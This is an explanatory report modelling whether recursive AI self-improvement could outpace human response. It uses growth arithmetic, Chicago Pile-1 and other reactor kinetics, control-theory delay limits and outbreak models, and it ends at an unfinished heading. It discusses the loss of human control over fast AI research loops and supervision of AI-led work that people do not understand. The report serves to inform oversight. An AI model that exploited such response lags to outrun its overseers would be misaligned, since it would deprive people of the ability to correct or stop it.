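# Can recursive self-improvement in AI outpace human response? Threshold and timing models

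## Feedback strength, cycle length and response time

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems. Each round of improvement can make the next more productive, and processes with that property, such as epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, sometimes grow very quickly. Researchers disagree about whether AI research will grow this way, and about whether companies, governments and the public would have time to react if it did. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes that AI capabilities could outpace society's ability to understand and respond, as well as technical safety research and deliberation inside AI companies.

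Whether recursive self-improvement outpaces human response depends on feedback strength, cycle length and response time. Feedback strength is how much each round of improvement adds to the next, and cycle length is how long a round takes. Response time is the time from the start of a problem until a human countermeasure takes effect, which includes noticing the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it.

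### Good's argument

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave people far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention they ever needed to make.

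Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean this as a prophecy of doom. In a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth, he thought it more probable than not that one would be built within the twentieth century. He did attach the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which many quotations omit but Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes.

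Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. If the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor achieves a 5 per cent improvement, and the gains keep halving, then every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but even an infinite chain never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. An explosion needs a further premise about the size of successive gains. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed one in 2010, the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, 2026) lists it alongside some thirty other formulations that have appeared since Good.

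Whether Good's premise holds is an empirical question. In a direct reply to Good, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and that the loop may stall for lack of something better software does not supply, such as computing power for experiments. Good's argument also does not specify how long each machine takes to produce the next, which could be an afternoon or ten years.

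### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. Lermen points out in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that in 2008 Yudkowsky meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. Most current uses are looser and differ from one another.

Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on its definition, and two statements from the AI company Anthropic used different ones. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reserved the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and added, "We are not there yet". By September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" (quoted in *Comprehension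 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). The statements are compatible because Amodei was describing AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI, a much weaker condition than full autonomy. Cunningham records that Clark has also distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the speed-up compounds.

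A research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, distinguishes three uses of the term "recursive self-improvement". Some people use it whenever AI capabilities feed back into AI research at all. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and a third group for a process that runs without people. It is easy to assume, wrongly, that a process that runs without people must also produce faster-than-exponential growth. A company could automate all of its research and still see progress slow because each gain was harder to achieve than the last. Feedback could also grow steadily stronger while people remained in essential roles.

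*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 technical papers and found the vocabulary of self-improvement used just as broadly, for everything from a model that revises its own draft to systems that conduct AI research. It grades the work by who checks the improvements. At one end, a person reviews each change. In the middle, where most of the work sits, an automatic test judges the changes while people audit the results and control release. At the other end, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes a compatible view, describing weak, non-autonomous loops as arguably already operating and leaving open whether stronger ones would bring dramatic growth or fizzle out.

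The broad sense of "recursive self-improvement" is more useful for a question about speed, since a loop that includes people can also run fast or slow. Ord uses the term this way, for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon taper off. The rest of this report uses the term in the same sense.

### The arithmetic of growth

The simplest model of a process that feeds on itself needs two numbers. The multiplication factor, k, is how many units the average unit produces in the next cycle: new infections per infection, or new fissions per fission. The generation time, T, is how long one trip around the loop takes. If a quantity starts at N₀, then after a time t it has reached

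N(t) = N₀ · k^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is just the number of cycles that fit into the time t, and each cycle multiplies the quantity by k. Setting k^(t/T) equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

doubling time = T · ln 2 / ln k

Doubling time depends on both feedback strength and cycle length, and stronger feedback can offset a longer cycle. In Ord's example, a loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two.

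If k = 1.1, each cycle adds 10 per cent, and the quantity doubles about every 7.3 cycles, however long a cycle lasts. If people need 30 days to bring a countermeasure into force, how far the quantity grows before then depends only on how many cycles fit into those 30 days.

| Length of one cycle | Cycles in 30 days | Growth before the response takes effect | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.16 | 1.6 per cent | 3.6 years |
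| 30 days | 1 | 10 per cent | 7 months |
| One week | 4.3 | 50 per cent | 7 weeks |
| One day | 30 | about 17-fold | 1 week |

The feedback is equally strong in every row. A month's delay hardly matters in the first row, but in the last row the problem grows to 17 times the size it was when the countermeasure was planned on the first day. When the cycle is long, raising the feedback strength has a limited effect over 30 days. With k = 2 and a six-month cycle, the quantity doubles every six months but grows only 12 per cent in the first 30 days.

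The growth that people face by the time they respond is 2 raised to the ratio of the response time to the doubling time. Small changes in this ratio have large effects once it is well above 1. With the one-day cycle, cutting the response time from 30 days to 15 reduces the growth from 17-fold to about fourfold, while a 60-day response raises it to about 300-fold.

The formula is an idealisation, and a fairly heavy one for AI research. It assumes that k and T stay fixed, which they seldom do for long in real processes. It also assumes smooth growth, as if a great many cycles were running at once and out of step. An AI company that releases one new model every six months progresses in steps, with no change in most 30-day windows and the whole 10 per cent in an occasional one. The formula also needs a quantity to count, and AI capability has no agreed unit, whereas neutrons are easy to count,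 at least in principle.

### Growth and acceleration

Writers often use "the threshold" for either of two different thresholds. One is the growth threshold, k = 1. The quantity grows when k is above 1 and shrinks toward zero when k is below 1, because each unit then leaves less than one successor. If k and T stay fixed, the growth is exponential, with a constant growth rate (the percentage added per year).

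A quantity is past the acceleration threshold if its growth rate rises as it grows. A quantity that stands at 100 and is adding 10 a year has a growth rate of 10 per cent. If it is adding 14 a year when it reaches 200, the rate has fallen to 7 per cent. If it is adding 20, the rate is still 10 per cent. If it is adding 28, the rate has risen to 14 per cent and will keep rising for as long as the same relation holds. The quantity is past the growth threshold in all three cases, but it is past the acceleration threshold only in the third. A steady exponential lies exactly on the boundary, which is why Cunningham and colleagues call it a knife-edge.

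Economists state the boundary as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. If a 1 per cent higher level of technology raises the pace of new improvements by more than 1 per cent, the growth rate climbs. Cunningham and colleagues add that the test must hold outside inputs such as human labour and computing power fixed, because otherwise a company could pass it by buying more chips. They call growth that passes the test "self-sustaining acceleration". In AI research, the condition for it depends on several such elasticities.

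*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines a "recursive reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The number measures whether a small gain in capability above the expected path builds on itself or fades, and its critical value is 1. Capability as a whole rises on both sides of that value, but if one leaves out the delay in the loop, progress speeds up only when the number is above 1. The number therefore belongs with the acceleration threshold, although its critical value makes it easy to confuse with k.

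Feedback below that threshold can still speed up progress substantially. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number stays below 1, yet AI reaches his marker for superintelligence after 74 years instead of 96. He chose the parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the years are not a forecast.

Neither threshold determines whether people can respond in time. The one-day cycle in the table is exactly at the acceleration threshold, so its growth rate never rises, yet it easily outpaces a 30-day response. A process that accelerates from a doubling time of several decades would leave people years to act if they noticed it, but noticing may be the hard part. Burtsev finds that a process just past his critical value can look like ordinary progress for some time, while heavy spending and more researchers can produce rapid progress without self-amplification, so a steep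 capability curve is poor evidence for or against self-amplification.

### Delay in the loop and delay in the response

A delay can help if it slows the improvement cycle, but harm if it slows the response. In the earlier example, a one-day cycle produced 17-fold growth in 30 days. If a 30-day wait were added to each cycle, making it 31 days long, growth over the same period would be just under 10 per cent. If the cycle stayed at one day and the response took 30 days longer instead, growth before the response took effect would be about 300-fold.

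The first nuclear reactor was manageable because a small share of its neutrons emerged seconds late, and this delay set the pace of the whole reaction. Burtsev derives a similar limit for AI research. In his model, extra research effort speeds up the amplification only to a point. Beyond that, the time it takes for an improvement to produce a better research tool limits growth. The maximum growth rate is the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by this delay, the same form as ln k / T in the simple formula. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a delay of half a year, an extra gain takes at least about 3.6 years to double, however much effort goes in.

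In practice, cycle length and response time affect each other. Requiring a person to approve each change before the next round begins lengthens the cycle, but it also means someone is already watching when something goes wrong. Removing that person shortens the cycle and probably lengthens the response, because whoever steps in later has to work out what the system has been doing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* raises this worry about work that an AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The human can do all of this without understanding the work, and response time has to include the time needed to understand it.

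## Chicago Pile-1: how delayed neutrons kept a growing reaction slow

In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, and this fission releases two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape or are absorbed by other materials, and the rest split more nuclei. The average number of further fissions that each fission causes is called k, and the chain reaction grows when k is above 1. Physicists can count neutrons and measure k to four decimal places, so a reactor shows the effect of cycle length more exactly than most self-reinforcing processes.

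Chicago Pile-1 was the first reactor to pass that threshold. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built it at the University of Chicago and first ran it on 2 December 1942. A neutron in a pile of this kind lasts about a thousandth of a second, yet the reaction rate took a minute or more to double.

### Approaching k = 1

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes a flattened ball of about 385 tons of graphite bricks holding some 46 tons of uranium metal and oxide. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium. The team built the pile in layers, and k rose with each layer because a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface.

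A pile with k below 1 still has some activity because uranium spontaneously releases a few neutrons, each of which starts a chain of fissions that dies out. An average chain contains about 1/(1 − k) neutrons, so the steady level of activity rises steeply as k approaches 1. Fermi's team measured this level by leaving indium foil near the centre overnight and counting the foil's radioactivity in the morning. They recorded 42 counts a minute with 15 layers in place, 470 with 36 and 12,400 with 54.

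The neutron count grows without limit as the pile nears its critical size, which makes it hard to extrapolate, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. That ratio falls to zero at the critical size, where k = 1, and he extrapolated from his readings that this would happen at about the 56th layer. The team stopped at the 57th. They had already put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile, and any one strip could keep k below 1. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006.

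### The run on 2 December

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes the day using interviews with participants. Fermi had the physicist George Weil withdraw the last control rod by hand, in steps. After each step the activity rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted, which meant k was still below 1. Late in the morning an automatic safety rod slammed in because the team had set its trip level too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

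In the afternoon Fermi asked Weil to pull the control rod out another foot and told a colleague that this time the trace would "climb and continue to climb". Every minute he worked out the percentage rate of rise on a slide rule. It stayed constant, as it does in exponential growth.

To stop the reaction, the team had automatic rods and a weighted rod on a rope, which a man stood ready to cut with an axe. Three others waited above the pile to pour a cadmium solution over it. Accounts of the shutdown differ. In the Department of Energy's history, Fermi ordered the weighted rod in, but in Fermi's own report, an automatic device tripped when the power reached about half a watt, and the safety rods went in.

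### Did the reaction grow 16,000-fold?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the experiment as part of an argument about AI in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes and so grew about 16,000-fold. Fourteen doublings do give a factor of 16,384, but Fermi's report does not support the doubling time or the duration.

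Fermi doesn't say how long the run lasted. He writes that with all the cadmium out, the intensity rose by about "a factor of 2 every minute", but he also gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes for the same condition. A relaxation time is normally the time a quantity takes to change by a factor of e, about 2.72. By that definition, two minutes corresponds to a doubling time of 83 seconds, which roughly fits his other figure. The physicist Henry Smyth drew on Fermi's report in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the atomic bomb project, but explained the relaxation time as the time to double. The two-minute doubling time may come from that explanation.

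The 28-minute figure comes from the Department of Energy's history, which gives 3:25 as the start of the run and 3:53 as the end. A footnote in that history gives 3:36 as the accepted official start time. The run would then have lasted 17 minutes, and doubling every two minutes, the reaction would have grown only about 360-fold.

The final power of half a watt gives a better check. By Fermi's conversion, it corresponds to about 2.2 million counts a minute on a foil at the centre. To reach that level by growing 16,000-fold, the reaction would have had to start at about 135 counts, the level of a pile less than half built. But spontaneous neutrons alone had produced 12,400 counts at layer 54, and the finished pile was almost certainly closer to critical just before the last rod withdrawal than it had been at that layer. The rise on the day was therefore probably less than 200-fold. Whether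 it took 17 or 28 minutes, the reaction needed more than two minutes to double, probably because Weil had not pulled the rod all the way out.

### Prompt and delayed neutrons

More than 99 per cent of the neutrons from a fission are prompt neutrons, which come out immediately. The rest are delayed neutrons, which certain unstable fragments of the split nucleus release later. These fragments have half-lives between 0.23 and 55.7 seconds, according to the IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency).

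The delayed fraction, β, depends on the fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares use 0.65 per cent, a common value for uranium-235. The IAEA gives about 0.7 per cent. *Kinetics*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, gives 0.75 per cent for a typical water-cooled reactor and 0.35 per cent for a fast reactor, which runs on neutrons that have not been slowed.

This small share matters because k in Fermi's pile was so close to 1. With k = 1.0006 and β = 0.0065, the prompt neutrons alone multiply by 1.0006 × 0.9935, or 0.994, per generation. Their chains die out in a fraction of a second, and the reaction keeps growing only because delayed neutrons start new chains.

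### The point-kinetics equations

Two equations describe how the power changes. P is the power, which is proportional to the number of neutrons. C is the stock of fragments that have yet to release their neutron, in the same units as P. Λ is the time from one prompt generation to the next, τ is the mean delay of the delayed neutrons, and ρ = (k − 1)/k is the excess over critical.

dP/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ) · P + C/τ

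dC/dt = (β/Λ) · P − C/τ

The first term of the first equation gives the effect of the prompt neutrons alone. It is negative as long as ρ is smaller than β, and the power would then collapse without the second term, which adds the neutrons released from the stock. In the second equation, fissions add fragments to the stock and decay removes them. The equations lump six groups of delayed neutrons into one, as MIT OpenCourseWare does, and assume that the power rises and falls together throughout the reactor.

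If ρ is well below β, the power adjusts to the stock within a fraction of a second, and dP/dt is small beside the other terms. Setting it to zero gives P = ΛC/(τ(β − ρ)). Substituting this into the second equation gives

dC/dt = (ρ/(β − ρ)) · C/τ

The stock, and the power with it, therefore grows at a constant rate, and the time it takes to grow by a factor of e is

e-fold time ≈ (β − ρ)τ/ρ

The prompt generation time Λ no longer appears in the equation, so the reaction grows at almost the same pace in this range whether a prompt generation lasts a thousandth of a second or a millionth.

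For Fermi's pile, ρ is 0.0006. *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (nuceng.ca, 2004), a Canadian teaching text, lists a mean delay of 12.5 seconds and a prompt lifetime of 0.001 seconds. With β = 0.0065, the e-folding time is (0.0065 − 0.0006) × 12.5/0.0006, or 123 seconds, which agrees with Fermi's relaxation time of about two minutes. Multiplying by ln 2 gives a doubling time of 85 seconds. The slightly different constants in the MIT slides give 80 seconds.

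If every neutron had been prompt, the e-folding time would have been Λ/ρ, or 1.7 seconds, and the doubling time 1.2 seconds. At the same k, the reaction would have doubled about 50 times in a minute instead of less than once.

Averaging the cycle times of the fast and slow neutrons describes the loop only while the fast neutrons depend on the slow ones to keep the reaction going. Since 0.65 per cent of the neutrons take 12.5 seconds and the rest take a thousandth of a second, the average cycle lasts about 0.08 seconds. The doubling-time formula for a simple loop, T · ln 2/ln k, then gives 95 seconds, which is close to the right answer. The method fails as ρ approaches β. At ρ = 0.65 per cent, it still gives a doubling time of nearly nine seconds, while the two equations give one second. Lecture slides from nuceng.ca (2004) warn against this kind of averaging and treat the two groups separately.

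The pile responded even more slowly closer to critical. Fermi found that the relaxation time was about four hours when one of the strips was one centimetre out from its critical position. An operator could hold the power steady by occasionally moving a rod a centimetre or two, mostly to offset changes in air pressure. The team had built a circuit to do this automatically, but rarely used it because manual control was so easy.

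### What happens as ρ passes β

When ρ reaches β, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction, and the reactor is prompt critical. The table gives doubling times from the full equations, with β = 0.65 per cent and τ = 12.5 seconds. The middle column uses the thousandth of a second assumed above for Fermi's pile. The last column uses 0.05 thousandths of a second, which the MIT slides give as typical of a water-cooled reactor.

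| Excess over critical, ρ | Doubling time, Λ = 1 millisecond | Doubling time, Λ = 0.05 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 per cent | 86 seconds | 85 seconds |
| 0.3 per cent | 11 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 0.5 per cent | 3.1 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| 0.65 per cent (prompt critical) | 1.0 second | 0.22 seconds |
| 0.8 per cent | 0.39 seconds | 0.023 seconds |
| 1 per cent | 0.19 seconds | 0.010 seconds |

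In the first rows, the two reactors have nearly the same doubling time because delayed neutrons determine the growth rate. Once the excess passes β, prompt neutrons determine it, and the reactor with the shorter prompt generation is about 20 times as fast. Raising the excess from 0.06 per cent to 1 per cent increases k by less than a hundredth, but it shortens the doubling time from nearly a minute and a half to a fifth of a second in the slower reactor and a hundredth of a second in the faster one.

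The doubling time falls steeply, but the fall begins well before prompt critical. At 0.5 per cent the reactor is still below prompt critical, yet its power already doubles about every three seconds, which leaves an operator very little time. The point at which people lose control therefore depends on their response time as well as on β.

Fermi's safety rods took about two seconds to go in. At k = 1.0006, about a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical, the power would grow by less than 2 per cent in that time. At prompt critical, it would quadruple in a pile like his and grow nearly 600-fold in the water-cooled reactor, if nothing else intervened.

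The IAEA works through a case with an excess of 1.2 per cent, a cycle of 60 millionths of a second and no delayed neutrons, and calculates that the power would grow by a factor of about 7 × 10⁸⁶ in one second. No real reactor contains enough uranium for that much growth. Heat would change the core or destroy it long before the power rose that far, and much depends on which happens first.

### SL-1 and Chernobyl

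SL-1 was a small prototype power reactor that the US Army operated in Idaho. On the evening of 3 January 1961, the reactor was shut down and three men were on top of it, working with the central control rod. At 9:01, according to a history by the Idaho National Laboratory, the reactor went prompt critical and blew up, killing all three.

The later reconstruction shows that they had little room for error. The central rod could start the reactor by itself, even with all the others fully inserted. Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident?* reports that raising it 16.7 inches would have made SL-1 critical, and raising it 20 inches would have made it prompt critical. A person lifting the rod by hand can cover the 3.3 inches between those points in a fraction of a second.

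The power then reached nearly 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the reactor's rating. Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences* puts the length of this pulse at about four milliseconds, while a human reaction takes around 200 milliseconds. The pulse ended partly because steam bubbles formed in the water and weakened the chain reaction, but the heat had already wrecked the core.

Engineers can make such a jump less likely by limiting how fast k can rise. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) explains that designers normally cap the speed of control rods to make an accident less severe if a rod is withdrawn continuously. A motor can have such a cap, but a man pulling a rod by hand does not.

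On 26 April 1986, the Chernobyl reactor in Ukraine amplified a rise in its own power. Operators were running a test at low power with most of the control rods withdrawn. In that type of reactor, graphite slowed the neutrons, while the cooling water mainly absorbed them. As power rose, more water turned to steam and fewer neutrons were absorbed, so k increased and power rose further.

In Fermi's pile, k stayed constant between rod movements, so the growth rate did too. At Chernobyl the growth rate rose with the power, which put the reactor past the acceleration threshold as well as the growth threshold. Someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, but the rods took about 18 seconds to go all the way in, and explosions destroyed the reactor within about ten. The rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends, which at first pushed water out of the bottom of the core and strengthened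 the reaction there.

### TRIGA: past the line on purpose

A uranium-235 reactor becomes prompt critical at about 0.65 per cent past critical. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a reactor explodes beyond that point, but it does not always. Operators of TRIGA research reactors, which are used at universities and laboratories, deliberately take them past prompt critical to produce short, intense bursts of neutrons. They do this by firing a control rod out of the core. The power rises to hundreds of megawatts or more and falls again within a few hundredths of a second, before a person or safety rod could act to end the pulse.

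The IAEA attributes this ability to specially designed fuel. TRIGA fuel mixes uranium with zirconium hydride, which puts much of the hydrogen that slows the neutrons inside the fuel, where it heats up as the fuel does. Hot hydrogen tends to give energy back to the neutrons, and faster neutrons cause fewer fissions. This effect is a form of damping, which weakens the feedback as the process grows, without anyone acting.

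A simplified model, which reactor physicists call the Nordheim–Fuchs model, shows why it works at such speed. During so short a pulse one can leave out the delayed neutrons. Let ρ₀ be the excess just after the rod comes out, E the heat released since then, and α the amount by which each unit of heat reduces the excess:

dP/dt = ((ρ₀ − β − αE)/Λ) · P

The power climbs until αE equals ρ₀ − β, when the hot fuel has brought the reactor back down to prompt critical. After the peak the power falls as quickly as it rose and releases the same amount of heat again, so the total is

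total heat = 2(ρ₀ − β)/α

The total heat released doesn't depend on the generation time Λ or on any human response time. Halving Λ makes the pulse half as long and its peak twice as high, but leaves the total heat unchanged. The reaction's own heat drives the damping, so the damping keeps up at any speed. A reactor can therefore survive going prompt critical, even when this happens faster than people can act.

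A TRIGA reactor can survive only jumps of limited size. In the same model, doubling the amount by which ρ₀ exceeds β doubles the heat and quadruples the peak power, so operators still have to limit the jump before they fire the rod. The damping also has to act early. In SL-1, steam could form only after heat had passed from the fuel into the water, whereas TRIGA fuel weakens the reaction as soon as the fuel gets hot.

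## How late a response can come: control theory and disease outbreaks

TRIGA fuel damps its own reaction at any speed, but a response that depends on people always lags. Control theory, the engineering study of steering systems by feedback, gives a limit on that lag, and epidemiologists have worked out a related limit for outbreaks.

### Continuous correction

Suppose a quantity x, counted as the excess over the level people want, grows at a rate a when left alone. Its doubling time is then ln 2/a. People push it back in proportion to its size, but the figure they act on is out of date by the response time, for which τ stands from here on:

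dx/dt = a · x(t) − K · x(t − τ)

K is the strength of the correction. Without a lag, any K above a makes x shrink. If there is a lag, though, K can also be too large. People keep correcting after the excess is gone, because their figures are out of date, and they push x below the target. Then they make the same mistake in the other direction. If K is large enough, each swing is bigger than the one before.

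To find where that happens, try a solution of the form x = e^(st), which turns the equation into

s = a − K · e^(−sτ)

At the upper limit for K the swings neither grow nor fade, so s is purely imaginary, s = iω. The real part of the equation then gives a = K cos(ωτ) and the imaginary part gives ω = K sin(ωτ). Dividing the second by the first and rearranging,

tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(aτ)

The relevant solution lies between 0 and π/2, where the tangent of an angle is always larger than the angle itself. The left side is therefore above 1, and a solution exists only if aτ is below 1. As aτ rises towards 1, the upper limit for K comes down to meet the lower limit, a. Beyond that point no K works. In doubling times, the condition is

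τ < doubling time/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 doubling times

For a quantity that doubles every four months, the limit is 5.8 months. The range of K that works shrinks well before that:

| Response time | aτ | Values of K that work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.17 | 1 to 8.4 times a |
| 3 months | 0.52 | 1 to 2.4 times a |
| 5 months | 0.87 | 1 to 1.2 times a |
| 6 months | 1.04 | none |

With a one-month lag, people can badly misjudge the growth rate and still choose a correction that works. With a five-month lag, they have to get the correction's strength right to within about 10 per cent, which is hard to do with a new problem.

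### An emergency stop

Continuous correction keeps a process running at a chosen level. An emergency stop only has to end the growth once, before x reaches a level that does serious damage. The time available is the number of doublings left:

allowed lag = log₂(damage level/present level) doubling times

If x is now at a hundredth of the damage level, people have 6.6 doubling times to respond, or about 27 months when x doubles every four months. If x is at a tenth of the damage level, they have 13 months. If it is at half, they have four months, which is less time than continuous correction would allow.

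A stop therefore depends heavily on early detection and on knowing the damage level. If that level is a tenth of what people assume, they have 13 months less than they think. The formula also assumes that the stop works completely. A measure that only halves the growth rate doubles the remaining time, but growth continues toward the damage level.

Chicago Pile-1 had both kinds of control, a rod that Fermi's team adjusted by hand and safety rods that ended the reaction. An AI company or a government would probably want both too, because stopping a useful process is expensive and people hesitate to do it on weak evidence.

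### Prediction as a substitute for speed

People who can't get fresher figures can sometimes calculate what the fresh figures would be. If u(s) is the correction they applied at time s, then the present value follows from the old one:

x(t) = e^(aτ) · x(t − τ) − ∫ e^(a(t−s)) · u(s) ds

The integral runs over the lag, from t − τ to t, and subtracts the corrections already made whose effect has not yet appeared in the figures. If people base their next correction on this estimate instead of the old reading, the lag drops out of the equation and any K above a works again. If the lag is in acting rather than measuring, they can run the same calculation forward to when the action will take effect.

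The weakness is the factor e^(aτ), which multiplies any error in the old reading along with the reading itself. With a doubling time of four months and a lag of a year, an error in the reading becomes eight times as large in the estimate. Errors in the growth rate are worse. If x really doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold in that year, while a forecast based on four months gives eightfold. A calculation from old data also can't include any new problem that starts during the lag.

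An uncertain lag also limits what prediction can do. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) reports an earlier result for a controller that must work at every lag from zero up to some maximum. For a system with a single growth rate a, no linear controller of fixed design can raise that maximum above 2/a. This is 2.9 doubling times, or 11.5 months in the four-month example, and is twice the limit for simple proportional correction. A controller built for one exactly known lag can handle a longer lag, but people who respond to an unfamiliar problem rarely know how long they will take.

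### *Respect the Unstable*

Engineers who build real systems stay well inside these limits. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, explained why in his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*. In the version printed in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*, Stein (2003) starts with balancing a broomstick on the hand. A stick of length L falls away from upright at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so a short stick falls faster than a long one. Stein could balance a long stick in front of an audience, but not a very short one.

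His measure of a controller's speed is its available bandwidth, Ω, the highest frequency at which it still responds dependably. For a person balancing a stick he puts it at 10 to 15 radians per second. A theorem by Hendrik Bode then limits the results. Feedback can suppress disturbances at some frequencies only by amplifying them at others, and Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never gets rid of it. An unstable system starts with extra dirt. If the designer spreads it evenly over the available bandwidth, the loop amplifies disturbances by a factor of

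e^(πa/Ω)

With Ω at 12, that comes to 2.4 for a three-foot stick, 4.4 for a one-foot stick and 8 for a six-inch stick. Stein finds that control becomes much harder for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half, where small imperfections are enough to make the loop fail. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses the same example to teach the effects of instability, delay and noise. Readers can check these effects by balancing an extensible pointer.

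The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was as hard to fly by hand as a one-foot stick is to balance. In some conditions its instability grew at a rate of 6 per second, a doubling time of about 0.12 seconds. Sensors, computers, hydraulics and the flexing of the fuselage all limited the control system's bandwidth, the tightest of them to about 40 radians per second. Several design teams looked for a controller that met the usual military safety margins, but they all failed, and Stein shows with a short calculation that no such controller existed. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification. Stein concludes, as a rule of thumb, that bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate of the instability.

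A bandwidth of Ω corresponds roughly to a lag of 1/Ω. By Stein's rule, the response time should then be about a seventh of the doubling time. For a four-month doubling time, that is two and a half weeks, compared with a theoretical limit of 5.8 months.

Stein also stresses that control of an unstable system works only within a certain range, because real corrections have a maximum size. Suppose people can remove at most U units a month in the equation above. Once a · x exceeds U, x grows whatever they do. If they can remove 10 units a month and x doubles every four months, they can no longer stop its growth once x passes 58 units. If they also need six months to prepare, they have to begin preparing by the time x reaches 20, because x nearly triples in six months.

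The Saab JAS-39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, crashed on landing in February 1989 because its control surfaces could not move as fast as the controller commanded, which made the oscillations grow. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second aircraft crashed in 1993 from similar causes. The Gripen was only about half as unstable as the X-29, which completed 374 test flights without an accident.

The controller for such a system must also keep working. Stein writes of aircraft that "if the controller fails, you eject or you die". Engineers therefore install several copies and let the majority overrule a faulty one, which takes three copies to survive one failure and five to survive two. Copies don't protect against a design error they all share, so the X-29 carried three digital channels and three simpler analogue ones. Operators can also disable a controller, as they did at Chernobyl. Stein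 estimates that the instability there was no faster than that of a ten-foot broomstick balanced on end, and that automatic shutdown would have had time to save the plant if it had been left on.

### Outbreaks and the timing of symptoms

The basic reproduction number, R0, is an outbreak's multiplication factor k at the start, before immunity or countermeasures lower it. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (2004), Fraser, Riley and colleagues asked when two simple measures, isolating people with symptoms and tracing and quarantining their contacts, can end an outbreak without a vaccine.

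They describe an infection by two curves that start on the day a person catches it. One gives how infectious the person is, and the other gives the chance that symptoms have not yet appeared. Together the curves determine θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without any. If isolation prevents a fraction ε of the transmission that would follow symptoms, the reproduction number falls to

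R0 · (1 − ε + εθ)

When isolation is perfect and immediate, ε is 1 and the outbreak shrinks only if θ < 1/R0, meaning that the average infected person infects fewer than one other before falling ill. Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 and θ for four infections from published studies. The last column below follows from their condition.

| Infection | R0 | θ | Highest R0 that perfect isolation alone can control |
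|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 (Hong Kong) | under 11 per cent | at least 9 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20 per cent | at least 5 |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30 to 50 per cent | 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | over 80 per cent | at most 1.25 |

SARS was the easiest of the four to control, and health authorities contained it in 2003. HIV spreads far more slowly than influenza, but isolating people with symptoms would have done little to stop it, because most transmission happens before symptoms appear. A slow process can therefore outpace a response if the signal that triggers the response comes late enough.

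Tracing contacts helps because it finds people before they have symptoms. In the model, it cut transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was more than 90 per cent effective. These are best-case estimates, because the model assumes that everyone mixes equally and that people are isolated as soon as symptoms appear. In Hong Kong, delays of two days or more before patients reached hospital persisted through the SARS outbreak. Fraser and colleagues account for such delays by counting all transmission before isolation in θ, so a slower response has the same effect as more transmission before symptoms.

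### How a few days' delay changed the odds

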